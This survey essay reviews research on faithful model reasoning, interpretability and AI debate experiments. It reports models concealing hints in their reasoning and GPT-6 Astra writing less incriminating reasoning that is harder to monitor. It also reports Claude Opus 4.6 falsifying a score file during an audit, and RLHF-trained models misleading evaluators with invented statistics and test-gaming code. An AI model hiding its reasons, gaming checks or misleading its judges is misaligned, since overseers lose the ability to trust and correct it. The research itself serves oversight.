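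Suppose half of a model's answers are flawless, and one answer is chosen from each random pair. On average, a quarter of the pairs will contain two flawless answers, a quarter will contain none, and half will contain one, so the choice matters only in that half. If choosing by the model's estimates finds the flawless answer in 90 per cent of those pairs, 70 per cent of all chosen answers will be flawless (25 + 45). If choosing by its critiques finds it in 70 per cent, the total is 60 per cent (25 + 35). The 10-point difference between discrimination and critique matters most to a judge, because it suggests that the model can tell that some answers are bad but cannot show a person why.

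Discrimination and critique both beat random choice whenever the model could do the task at all. On summaries, discrimination also beat critique. Stronger models wrote better critiques, which helped people find flaws, but the gap between their discrimination and critique was about the same as in weaker models. Discrimination also did better on logic puzzles in which the model had to satisfy a list of conditions, but critique did better on six-digit addition and reading-comprehension questions.

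Discrimination still did better than critique on summaries, even though this test favours critique. Something outside the model checks each criticism, so the model can offer one it is unsure of and let the checker reject it. But some of discrimination's lead may not come from knowledge of flaws. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model might recognise from the style which person wrote a summary and rate it badly because that person's work is often poor. The model would then have a reason to doubt the summary but no flaw to report, much like the physicist who finds an argument "a bit fishy". The measurements also relied on human ratings, and people missed flaws and disagreed on about a quarter of comparisons.

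These were models of the GPT-3 generation that had learned only by imitating human examples. Later work suggests that critique can improve separately from answering. *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared o1-mini, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length, with ordinary language models that were about as good at answering questions directly. The ordinary models were much worse at critique, and some could do worse when they criticised their own work than when they did not.

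*DistressBench* (2026) tested newer models on replies to people in crisis. Graders scored each reply against a list of things a good reply should contain, such as resources the person can use. When a reply had missed something, the testers gave the model the criterion and checked whether it could tell text that met it from text that didn't. Across 22 models, failures on this check accounted for only 4.1 per cent of the lost score. Yet even when the testers gave a model back its own account of what was missing, it met the criterion only 53.2 per cent of the time.

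Discrimination was easier here than in 2022 because the model was given the criterion. Some omissions may also have been disagreements, since the models explicitly defended the omission in 39.4 per cent of their justifications for leaving out practical resources.

Researchers have also found unspoken knowledge by looking inside models. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) cites a finding by Orgad and colleagues that a model may encode the right answer yet consistently give a wrong one. The essay uses such results to challenge the natural assumption that a system sensitive to its own errors can draw on that sensitivity when it assesses its own reasoning.

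*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when researchers inserted mistakes into models' written reasoning, the models could still reach the right answer without ever mentioning a mistake. The researchers found an internal pattern linked to this recovery and could control how well the models detected errors by adjusting it. A judge reading this reasoning would see a flawed argument followed by a correct conclusion that it doesn't support.

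### Written reasoning that leaves out the reason

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may not show how they reached their conclusions. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which a model's stated reasons are the ones that produced its answer.

In the standard test, a model answers a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the change, and faithful reasoning should mention the hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, credits the approach to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that such hints could sway models whose written reasoning never mentioned them.

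In 2025 Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced its answer only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so a judge can't assume that a detailed account is faithful. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, the models used hints more but mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

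Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of the same six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The models acknowledged between 39.7 per cent (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9 per cent (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of the hints that changed their answers. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. The models least often acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer (35.5 per cent).

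These rates depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Three automatic methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so a difference of a few points between two models means little.

A hint test can detect only the influences that researchers have planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) instead looks for inconsistencies on ordinary questions. A model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked whether it is shorter, with a plausible argument each time. Something other than the arguments is then probably producing the answers. Models trained to reason generally did better on this kind of test but were not entirely faithful.

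The judge may also see only the final answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, took 10,506 cases in which a model chose a wrong answer suggested by a hint, and searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words connected with the hint.

| Where the words appeared | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and final answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
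| Final answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which had the highest rate of acknowledgement in the first study, mentioned the hint only in its reasoning in 92.5 per cent of its cases here. Someone who read only its answers would therefore usually miss the acknowledgement. Where models mentioned the hint also depended on the kind of hint. When a model followed the professor, it mentioned the professor in both its reasoning and its answer 58.8 per cent of the time. When the hint was information the model was not supposed to have, such as a leaked answer, it mentioned the hint only in its reasoning 62.7 per cent of the time.

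Counting words is a crude method because search terms such as "source" and "pattern" can easily appear in reasoning that has nothing to do with the hint. Long reasoning is more likely than a short answer to contain them by chance, so some of the missing acknowledgements may reflect only the brevity of the answers.

Brevity is a weaker reason for leaving information out when the user needs it. *RPCBench* (2026) tested models on requests for recommendations that rested on a faulty premise. In roughly 24,600 responses the model's reasoning identified the fault, but 26.9 per cent of these responses didn't mention it in the final answer. This omission rate ranged from 12 to 73 per cent across four groups of errors.

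Developers also read models' reasoning to look for misconduct, which may be getting harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. The evidence comes largely from tests in which the model was told to avoid detection, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely overall to violate safety restrictions. OpenAI still concluded that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading what the models write.

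### What a model can put into words

Another way to audit a model is to examine its internal activity. As the model processes text, each layer of its network updates a long list of numbers, and some patterns in those numbers represent concepts such as a country or a mistake. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) investigated which of these patterns a model can report.

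For each word in the model's vocabulary, the researchers estimated how a small change in the numbers at a given layer would affect the model's tendency to produce that word, immediately or later. They averaged the effects over a thousand texts to separate the model's general readiness to produce a word from the word's use in one sentence. Mathematicians call a table of such effects a *Jacobian*, so the team named the method the Jacobian lens and the activity it picks out the *J-space*. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the J-space holds a few dozen concepts at a time.

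In one experiment, the team told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, the pattern for "soccer" was prominent in its J-space. When the team replaced that pattern with the one for "rugby", the model said "rugby".

The team then tested whether the rest of the model's activity could drive its reports as well. They divided the model's representation of each concept into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 per cent of the representation's variance. The team scaled both parts to the same strength and used each to swap one concept for another. The inside part put the new concept among the model's five likeliest answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the outside part. The outside part's 5 per cent disappeared when the team prevented that part from changing the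 J-space.

A model can therefore use information that its reports don't draw on, much as people use tacit knowledge. Anthropic describes an experiment in which a model read a Spanish passage while researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. The model wrongly said that the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish.

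The model becomes able to report some of this information when someone asks for it. Gurnee and colleagues had the model predict the next word of a story set in the past. It chose the right tense, but "past" never appeared among the leading J-space words until they asked the model when the events took place. A judge may therefore learn more from a model by asking specific questions, if she knows which ones to ask.

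The J-space can also contain an assessment that the model could state but hasn't. When Claude reads code with a bug that nobody has pointed out, the J-space contains "ERROR". This is closer to discrimination than to critique, because the word doesn't show which line is wrong or why. In its basic form, the lens finds only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary, and the main results come from Anthropic's own models.

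### Does a justification have to be the real reason?

A judge may not need to know how a model reached its conclusion. The equation 83 × 97 = 8,051 shows that 8,051 isn't prime, even if the model got the factors from a leaked answer key.

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) defend a general version of this view. They distinguish *motivating* reasons, which move someone to act, from *normative* reasons, which count in favour of the act. In their example, John thinks he may have caught a disease and donates blood to find out, because this is easier than going to his doctor for a test. The convenience explains his choice but doesn't justify it, since a test at the doctor's would not have put other people at risk.

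Babic and colleagues' main analogy is an appeals court. The court asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound and doesn't try to discover what she was really thinking, even if it suspects that she favours the prosecution because she used to be a prosecutor. Similarly, if an algorithm places a patient low in the queue for a kidney, he should be able to get a morally acceptable case for that decision, based perhaps on his need, his chance of surviving and the claims of other patients. Someone can develop this case after the algorithm has decided. Babic and colleagues conclude that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if nobody can explain how it works.

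In *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, Slosser and Olsen (2025) make a similar argument about administrative law. An official's private motives may have no bearing on whether a decision is lawful, and the reasons he gives are supposed to be his institution's. They argue that an AI system's lack of motives doesn't matter if it can produce equally good reasons. They are replying to Sarid and Ben-Zvi, who hold that the law is concerned with reasons the decision-maker actually considered. Sarid and Ben-Zvi argue that people are not black boxes in this respect, because others can ask for their reasons and scrutinise the answers.

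A reason fitted to a decision afterwards can be worthless. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models* reports an example that Babic gave in 2022. A judge denies a prisoner parole, and the court clerk explains that the prisoner was wearing an orange shirt. If every prisoner the judge turned down wore orange, the clerk's explanation would fit the record perfectly. Babic was criticising software that "explains" a complex model's decision by fitting a simpler model to it afterwards.

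The orange shirt didn't influence the judge, and it isn't a reason to refuse parole. Suppose the clerk had instead cited three recent assaults in prison. These are a reason to refuse parole even if the judge never knew about them, and an appeals court can check that they happened. Citing them would be a much better justification, although no more faithful to the judge's reasoning than citing the shirt.

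The clerk was looking only for reasons to refuse parole. If the judge had granted it, the clerk might have cited the prisoner's job offer and good references. Suppose the clerk can write a convincing document for 95 of every 100 correct decisions and 90 of every 100 incorrect ones. Reading one then multiplies the odds that the decision was correct by only 95/90, so someone who began at even odds would be about 51 per cent sure. Even if every statement in the document were true and relevant, the document would be almost no evidence that the judge was right.

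A model that takes its answer from a hint and then writes a scientific argument for it is much like the clerk. The user also needs to know about the missing hint, because an answer taken from a professor's remark is probably no more reliable than the professor. The need is even clearer when a model's reasoning identifies a faulty premise and its answer doesn't mention it. The user then loses a normative reason to doubt the answer, whatever caused the model to give it.

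Hidden motives matter most when a judge can check only part of the work. In an audit before its release, Claude Opus 4.6 was given the task of improving a system's performance score. It edited the file containing the score instead, and Anthropic found that "manipulation" appeared in its J-space while it typed the false values. A model with a hidden motive could give sound reasons for every change a reviewer inspected and do damage elsewhere.

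Babic and colleagues concede part of this. They accept that decision-makers can give false justifications and note that evidence of a bribe would matter to an appeals court. They also want people to do the moral reasoning and require the model to be reliable. Their argument depends heavily on this last condition, since a judge who already knows that a system is reliable needs much less from its explanation.

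So faithfulness matters more when the judge can check less. Anyone who can multiply can check the factors of 8,051, whatever their source. But an official who has to take most of the argument for a particle accelerator on trust needs to know whether the system would have told her if its reasoning had counted against the design.

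## Whether judges reach the truth from explanations: experiments from 2022 to 2026

The 2018 theorem describes ideal debaters, and the 2020 debates produced an informed impression but no success rate. To measure how often judges reach the truth from explanations, researchers need questions that they can answer but the judge can't. They also need someone to argue for false answers, because a judge who hears only true explanations can get a perfect score by believing everything.

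Many of the trials used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Because the stories are invented, people can't answer the questions from general knowledge, but they can find the answers by reading carefully. Someone who has read a story can therefore play the expert for a judge who hasn't.

### Quotations helped and arguments did not

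Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced writers to argue for one of two answers to each question. Half of the arguments supported the wrong answer. Each argument was at most 500 characters long and came with one to three quotations from the story. The team asked 194 online workers to choose between the answers and gave them 90 seconds to look at the story. Depending on the round, workers had only the story, the story and the quotations, or the story, the quotations and both arguments.

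Workers did worst with the story alone and best with the story and the quotations. Adding the arguments didn't help. Workers who said they had read the quotations were more accurate than those who hadn't, but reading the arguments made no significant difference.

The two arguments had not responded to each other, which might have been the problem. So Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added a round of counter-arguments, chose the better half of a pool of 32 judges and gave them up to five minutes for each judgement. In one question, about an alien ship that has captured some humans, the right answer was that the ship wants to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer was that it wants to deliver them to bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the same line about the ship's worry that its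 masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The honest side objected that the story never mentions bounty hunters, but a judge could confirm this only by checking the whole story.

With quotations alone, the judges were right 74.8 per cent of the time, wrong 17.5 per cent, and otherwise abstained. With arguments and counter-arguments as well, they were right 72.2 per cent of the time and wrong 20.7 per cent. The difference was not statistically significant. Poor writing probably doesn't explain why the arguments didn't help, since two raters gave them an average of more than 7 out of 10.

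### Gains when the judge cannot see the text

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the judge could not read the story and saw only the passages that the debaters quoted. Most of the debaters belonged to New York University's debate team. In each turn they could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation that the software marked as genuine, so a round revealed at most about 1.8 per cent of an average story. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop, but each extra round slightly lowered her score.

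The team compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single expert argues unopposed for one answer. The expert argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes him is right half the time. Judges reached the right answer in 84 per cent of debates and 74 per cent of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter.

The judges' mistakes suggest that more skilled experts might make debate more reliable and consultancy less reliable. In 46 per cent of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which a more skilled debater would do less often. In 52 per cent of the consultancies they got wrong, the consultant had kept the relevant evidence from them, which a more skilled consultant would do more often. But when GPT-4 played the experts, debate was no better than consultancy. Michael and colleagues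 thought GPT-4 might not yet be good enough at arguing or deceiving for an opponent to make a difference.

A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, did find a difference when language models were the experts. They also hid the story from the judges and limited each transcript to 900 words.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
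|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

In an earlier study, people who could read the stories had scored 89 per cent on the hard questions, so debate brought the human judges close to readers' accuracy. The team had selected these 21 judges from a group of 30 because they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts well.

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the experts were by having one model write several arguments, up to 16 in the main trials, and another pick the most convincing. With consultants, this made model judges less accurate, as one would expect if the selection helps a liar find an argument that works. Judges became more accurate with debaters, because the selection helped the side with the true answer more than the other side. This directly supports the claim by Irving and colleagues that it is harder to lie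 than to refute a lie, at least for stories and genuine quotations.

### Gaining facts or getting better at checking

The judges in these two trials began with almost no information about the story, and much of their gain may have come from learning what it said. If the question is whether a character kept his promise, and the honest debater quotes the sentence in which he breaks it, the judge can see who is right without any skill in evaluating arguments. The debaters also could not forge quotations, just as those in the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits could not forge pixels.

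The advantage of debate shrinks when judges can read the passage themselves. As Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), this suggests that some of the gain came from finding evidence rather than from better checking. The 2022 results fit this explanation, since quotations helped those judges and arguments didn't.

Finding evidence is still useful. The judges in the consultancies also saw genuine quotations but did worse than those in the debates, so it helped to have an opponent who would supply the quotations the consultant left out. Christiano hoped for this when he asked that explanations include counterevidence. But the official who must approve a particle accelerator may already have the whole design. She needs to know whether its physics is right, and a debater can't settle that by pointing to a page.

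In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues had weaker models judge stronger ones on mathematics, programming and logic, with nothing hidden from the judge. Elasky and colleagues report that debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy in this setting. Carro, Mester and colleagues add in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) that debate did not consistently beat asking the judge to answer alone, and that it could make the judge less accurate when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

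### Human judges and real science

In a trial published in October 2026, Carro and colleagues asked people to judge debates about science and technology. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in three turns of at most 100 words each. They analysed judgements from 507 people, each of whom took part in one session.

One topic was supersonic aircraft. Participants first chose between two general statements, that humans have built aircraft that can fly at the speed of sound or faster, or that they have not managed to do so reliably. They then chose between two narrower statements about what the US government did in the 1970s. The true statement was that it banned supersonic passenger flights and so held back an existing market, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research and lost interest when the idea proved unworkable. In the debate, one side pointed out that Concorde began passenger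 service in 1976, and the other replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. Participants, who had agreed not to look anything up, read the debate and then chose again between the narrower statements.

The team used the general question to control what people believed at the start. They aimed for about half of each group to hold the right general belief, and where one side was too large, they dropped some of its responses at random. Otherwise, a high score after the debate might only mean that most people already knew the answer. With a mixed group, the team could also see whether people gave up true beliefs as well as false ones after a debate.

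| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.25% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.75% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 people | 16 people |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 people | 18 people |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58 → 68 | 57 → 73 |

The *p*-value for debate was 0.028, so a change at least this large would occur less than 3 per cent of the time if debate made no difference. Consultancy moved about as many people away from the truth as towards it, and everyone was more confident afterwards.

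The two groups started at different levels, partly because the balancing worked better for debate (47 people with the right general belief and 45 with the wrong one) than for consultancy (48 and 32). Their final scores differ by about nine points, which could easily be chance in groups of this size. The stronger evidence is that 19 people in the debate group changed for the better and only 4 for the worse.

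A score of 57.6 per cent is too low to rely on. Guessing between two answers would score 50 per cent on average, and with only 92 people the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 47 to 67 per cent. Barnes's team had wanted judges to be right more than 90 per cent of the time. Most people who began with the wrong general belief were still wrong after hearing a capable model argue for the truth, though their accuracy rose from 20 to 44 per cent.

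Accuracy was somewhat higher when only confident judgements were counted. When Carro and colleagues combined this group with people who had read a debate before joining a discussion, 61.3 per cent of judgements were correct. Among judgements made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75 per cent were correct, but only 27.6 per cent of judgements reached that level of confidence.

Voting also helped. The team sorted answers that people had already given into 72 groups of three, each from people who had read the same debate, and gave more weight to the more confident votes. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it (*p* = 0.028). Part of this rise is arithmetic, because voting strengthens whichever way people already lean. If three people judge independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time, their majority is right about 65 per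 cent of the time, but if each is right only 45 per cent of the time, it is right about 43 per cent of the time. Voting helped here because the debate had made people lean towards the truth.

Letting people talk to one another did not have this effect. After participants discussed the debate in a chat room for three to ten minutes, their accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71.

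### Model judges

Because models often replace human judges during training, Carro and colleagues also showed the debates to language models weaker than Claude Opus 4.5. These judges already knew many of the facts, so in some trials the team instructed each one to hold either the right or the wrong general belief. The table gives accuracy before and after the debate, with *p*-values adjusted for the number of tests.

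| Judge | No assigned belief | Assigned belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% (*p* = 0.044) | 51.5% → 52.5% (*p* = 1.0) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% (*p* = 0.16) | 52.5% → 53.8% (*p* = 1.0) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% (*p* = 1.0) | 50.3% → 60.1% (*p* < 0.001) |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% (*p* = 1.0) | 53.8% → 60.9% (*p* = 0.022) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% (*p* = 0.068) | 52.3% → 50.8% (*p* = 1.0) |

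Three of the ten changes are statistically significant, all of them improvements. But no model improved significantly in both conditions, and a much smaller model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent without an assigned belief (*p* < 0.01).

Claude Sonnet 4's average accuracy with assigned beliefs stayed flat because judges given the right belief and judges given the wrong one changed in opposite directions. After a debate, accuracy went from 91 to 93 per cent with the right belief and from 13 to 8 per cent with the wrong one, so both groups moved slightly further towards what they had been told to believe. After a consultancy, accuracy fell from 92 to 75 per cent with the right belief and rose from 11 to 21 per cent with the wrong one, as one would expect of a judge that tends to agree with whoever is speaking.

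These results may be weak evidence of how models revise real beliefs. The judges were told to answer from an assigned point of view but to change their minds if the debate gave them good enough reasons, and a model might prioritize either instruction.

Panels of seven model judges were not significantly more accurate than panels of three. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate and one disagreed with the other two, it changed its answer more often when it had been right than when it had been wrong.

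### When a critic helps

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues investigated when debate helps a model judge that can see everything relevant. They used 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require working out a rule from example grids and applying it to a new one. A strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution and argued for it. A critic then said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The comparison condition was a form of consultancy, with no critic. It was fairer than earlier versions because no model had to defend an answer it considered false.

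The team scored the judges by *macro-F1*. Simple accuracy can flatter a judge that always gives the same verdict. If 75 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge approves them all, it is 75 per cent accurate but has caught no errors. To calculate macro-F1, one first takes each verdict, "correct" and "incorrect", separately:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. The judge that approves everything scores 150/175 = 0.86 on correct solutions and 0 on incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.43.

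| Proposer and critic → judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge made its own check, without → with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B → Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro → Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 → Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B → gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B → Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

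The gains in the top three rows are statistically significant, though the first fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. The last column comes from a review of transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps if two conditions hold:

- The critic is better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic and the judge were about equally good at this.
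- The judge treats the critic's statements as claims to check. If the critic says that a program fails on an empty list, the judge can work through the program with an empty list and see. In the two pairings without a gain, judges often just summarised the critic's opinion.

The first condition also explains why a better judge gains less from debate. When the team replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model, the benefit of debate fell from 14.0 to 3.3 points because the new judge was much better without a critic but no better with one.

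Almost all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, and using a second independent consultant instead of a critic did not produce the same gain. The lack of benefit from further rounds fits poorly with the theory of debate, which relies on long exchanges to narrow a dispute step by step. But these disputes may have been short enough for one good objection to settle them.

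Five pairings are too few to establish the rule. Both conditions held in all three successes and neither held in the two failures, so the trial can't show whether either condition would be enough alone. The three successful pairings were also the most capable, and two of them were the only pairings that used puzzles. Elasky and colleagues call their finding a hypothesis, and it would need testing on pairings chosen in advance.

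### Explanations that make an answer checkable

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld had already proposed a more general version of the second condition in 2023. They argued that an explanation helps someone taking advice from an AI only to the extent that it lets her verify the answer. An account of which factors a model weighed may be accurate and still not help her tell whether this answer is right.

Parrish and colleagues cite several earlier user studies in which explanations helped people with tasks such as medical diagnosis and detecting deception. But they also cite Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021), who objected that the models in these studies were better at the task than the people. If a model is right 90 per cent of the time and a person 70 per cent, the person can gain 20 percentage points by copying the model's answers without reading its explanations. Where people and models were about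 equally good, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations did not significantly improve accuracy.

The later trials mostly fit the thesis. In 2022, workers could click on a quotation to see it in context, and the help came from the quotations. In 2026, the critics that helped had judges who tested their claims, and a claim about a failing input or a mismatched grid is easy to test.

Carro and colleagues' human judges moved towards the truth even though they weren't allowed to look anything up, which is harder to explain. Some may have half-remembered the facts about Concorde and needed only a reminder, which would be a kind of check. Others may have trusted the side that gave names and dates over the side that spoke in generalities, which Goldman called indirect justification. The trial can't distinguish between these possibilities. A system that had learned to invent plausible names and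 dates would mislead judges who relied on such details.

### Questions far beyond the judge

In every one of these trials, somebody could settle the question without the debate, by reading the story, looking up the history of Concorde or running the program. Experimenters need an independent answer to score the judges, so they have mostly studied judges who lacked a fact or enough time, rather than judges who could never have followed the reasoning, as may be true in the accelerator case.

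The little evidence about wider gaps between judges and debaters is inconsistent. Kenton and colleagues found that debate could hurt judges much weaker than the debaters, and Gemma-3-4B's fall fits that. But people gained from debate, even though Carro and colleagues presume they are the furthest behind Claude Opus 4.5. The difficulty of the questions clearly matters. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which used trained debaters, judges were right after 82.5 per cent of debates on easier questions and 65.7 per cent on harder ones.

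The trials also don't settle the worry about obfuscated arguments. A debate of 600 or 900 words is too short for a liar to hide one flaw among thousands of steps, and nobody in these trials was looking for such arguments, as Barnes and Christiano had been. Even a good result wouldn't have shown that a judge can learn everything a system knows. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes the aim of its debates as letting a weaker judge learn whatever the debater "could fully justify" to it, which leaves out any conclusion the debater can't justify in that way.

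Finally, most of the AI debaters were ordinary models instructed to argue for an assigned answer, and developers had trained many of them to be truthful. They had little practice at deceiving these judges and had received no reward for it. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* and the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describe the exceptions, experiments that trained models to persuade the judge, even of a false answer. Khan and colleagues applied milder pressure by selecting the most convincing of up to 16 arguments, and even this made model judges less accurate when the debater had no opponent.

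## What happens when models are trained to convince, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, several teams have trained models to win a judge's approval and then checked whether their answers became more accurate. This training comes closer to Christiano's assumption of maximally compelling explanations. The results have depended largely on whether the reward included anything besides the judge's approval.

### More approval without more right answers

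Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic test with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained two language models, each with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which was small even in 2024. One model chose between two answers to a QuALITY question and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve problems from the APPS collection.

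Nobody told either model to mislead anyone. The team rewarded them using automatic stand-ins for human approval. For the reading questions, it tried two other models as stand-ins. One had learned to predict how people rate arguments about these stories, and the other had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the replies of two chatbots. For the programs, a pilot study had shown that people usually write two or three simple tests, so the team rewarded the model if its program passed the two easiest tests in the collection.

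The team then had people judge answers to 250 questions of each kind. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to judge each reading answer and could see the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups saw answers from before and after the training without knowing which was which.

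| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, ratings of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the models were right about as often as before. The last column covers only questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't come from a change in which questions it missed. In the second row, evaluators who had the passage did worse than a coin toss after the training.

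These figures limit how much an evaluator's approval can raise the odds that an answer is right. If he approves every right answer, his approval in the second row multiplies those odds by 1/0.410, or about 2.4, before the training and 1/0.651, or about 1.5, after it. If half of all answers are right, the chance that an approved answer is right then falls from 71 to 61 per cent.

The evaluators worked just as hard on the trained model's output. They used the full three minutes for reading answers from both versions, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). But the trained model's faulty programs often passed every test the students wrote, and they were harder to read. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8 per cent of the official tests but all of the evaluator's. The untrained model's program passed 58.3 per cent of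 the official tests, but its mistake was easy to find.

On the reading questions, the untrained model sometimes switched mid-argument from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained model argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. It supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up economic statistics, which an evaluator gave as a reason for agreeing. The debaters in the earlier QuALITY trials couldn't do this, because software checked their quotations.

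When Wen and colleagues used actual correctness as the reward, the models became more accurate and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often, which suggests that the original reward was at fault. The programming reward was especially crude, and a better imitation of human judgement might have left less to exploit. The team also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified bad programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on the models in this study. A method that catches deliberate sabotage may therefore miss answers that become misleading as a side effect of training.

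### Training solutions for a weaker checker

Rewarding correctness alone can cause a different problem, a loss of *legibility*, which is how easily a weaker judge can check a solution. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) describes a model from the GPT-4 family trained only to get the right answers to school mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

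Kirchner and colleagues tried to preserve legibility with a game between a large model, the *prover*, and a much smaller one, the *verifier*. Each round went as follows:

1. The team trained the verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using the true answers.
2. They trained the prover in two roles. As a *helpful* prover, it earned most for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. As a *sneaky* prover, it earned most for incorrect solutions that convinced the verifier.
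3. They added the new solutions to the verifier's training data and began the next round with fresh copies of both models.

Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. The team trained new attackers against verifiers whose initial training had used about a hundredth as much computing power as the prover's. After the first round, none of the attackers found a way to fool these verifiers within 8,000 steps.

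The helpful prover became more accurate, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were about as easy to check as the ones the model had written before the game. The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler, such as slightly misreading a sentence when turning it into an equation, and people became worse at spotting them. This last result comes from a pilot study, and Kirchner and colleagues say its design may be flawed.

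So the game improved completeness for human checkers but may have worsened soundness. The verifier was trained on each new batch of sneaky solutions, while the people had no such training. It seems plausible that people would also improve if they practised on sneaky solutions and then learned the true answers, but the experiment didn't test this.

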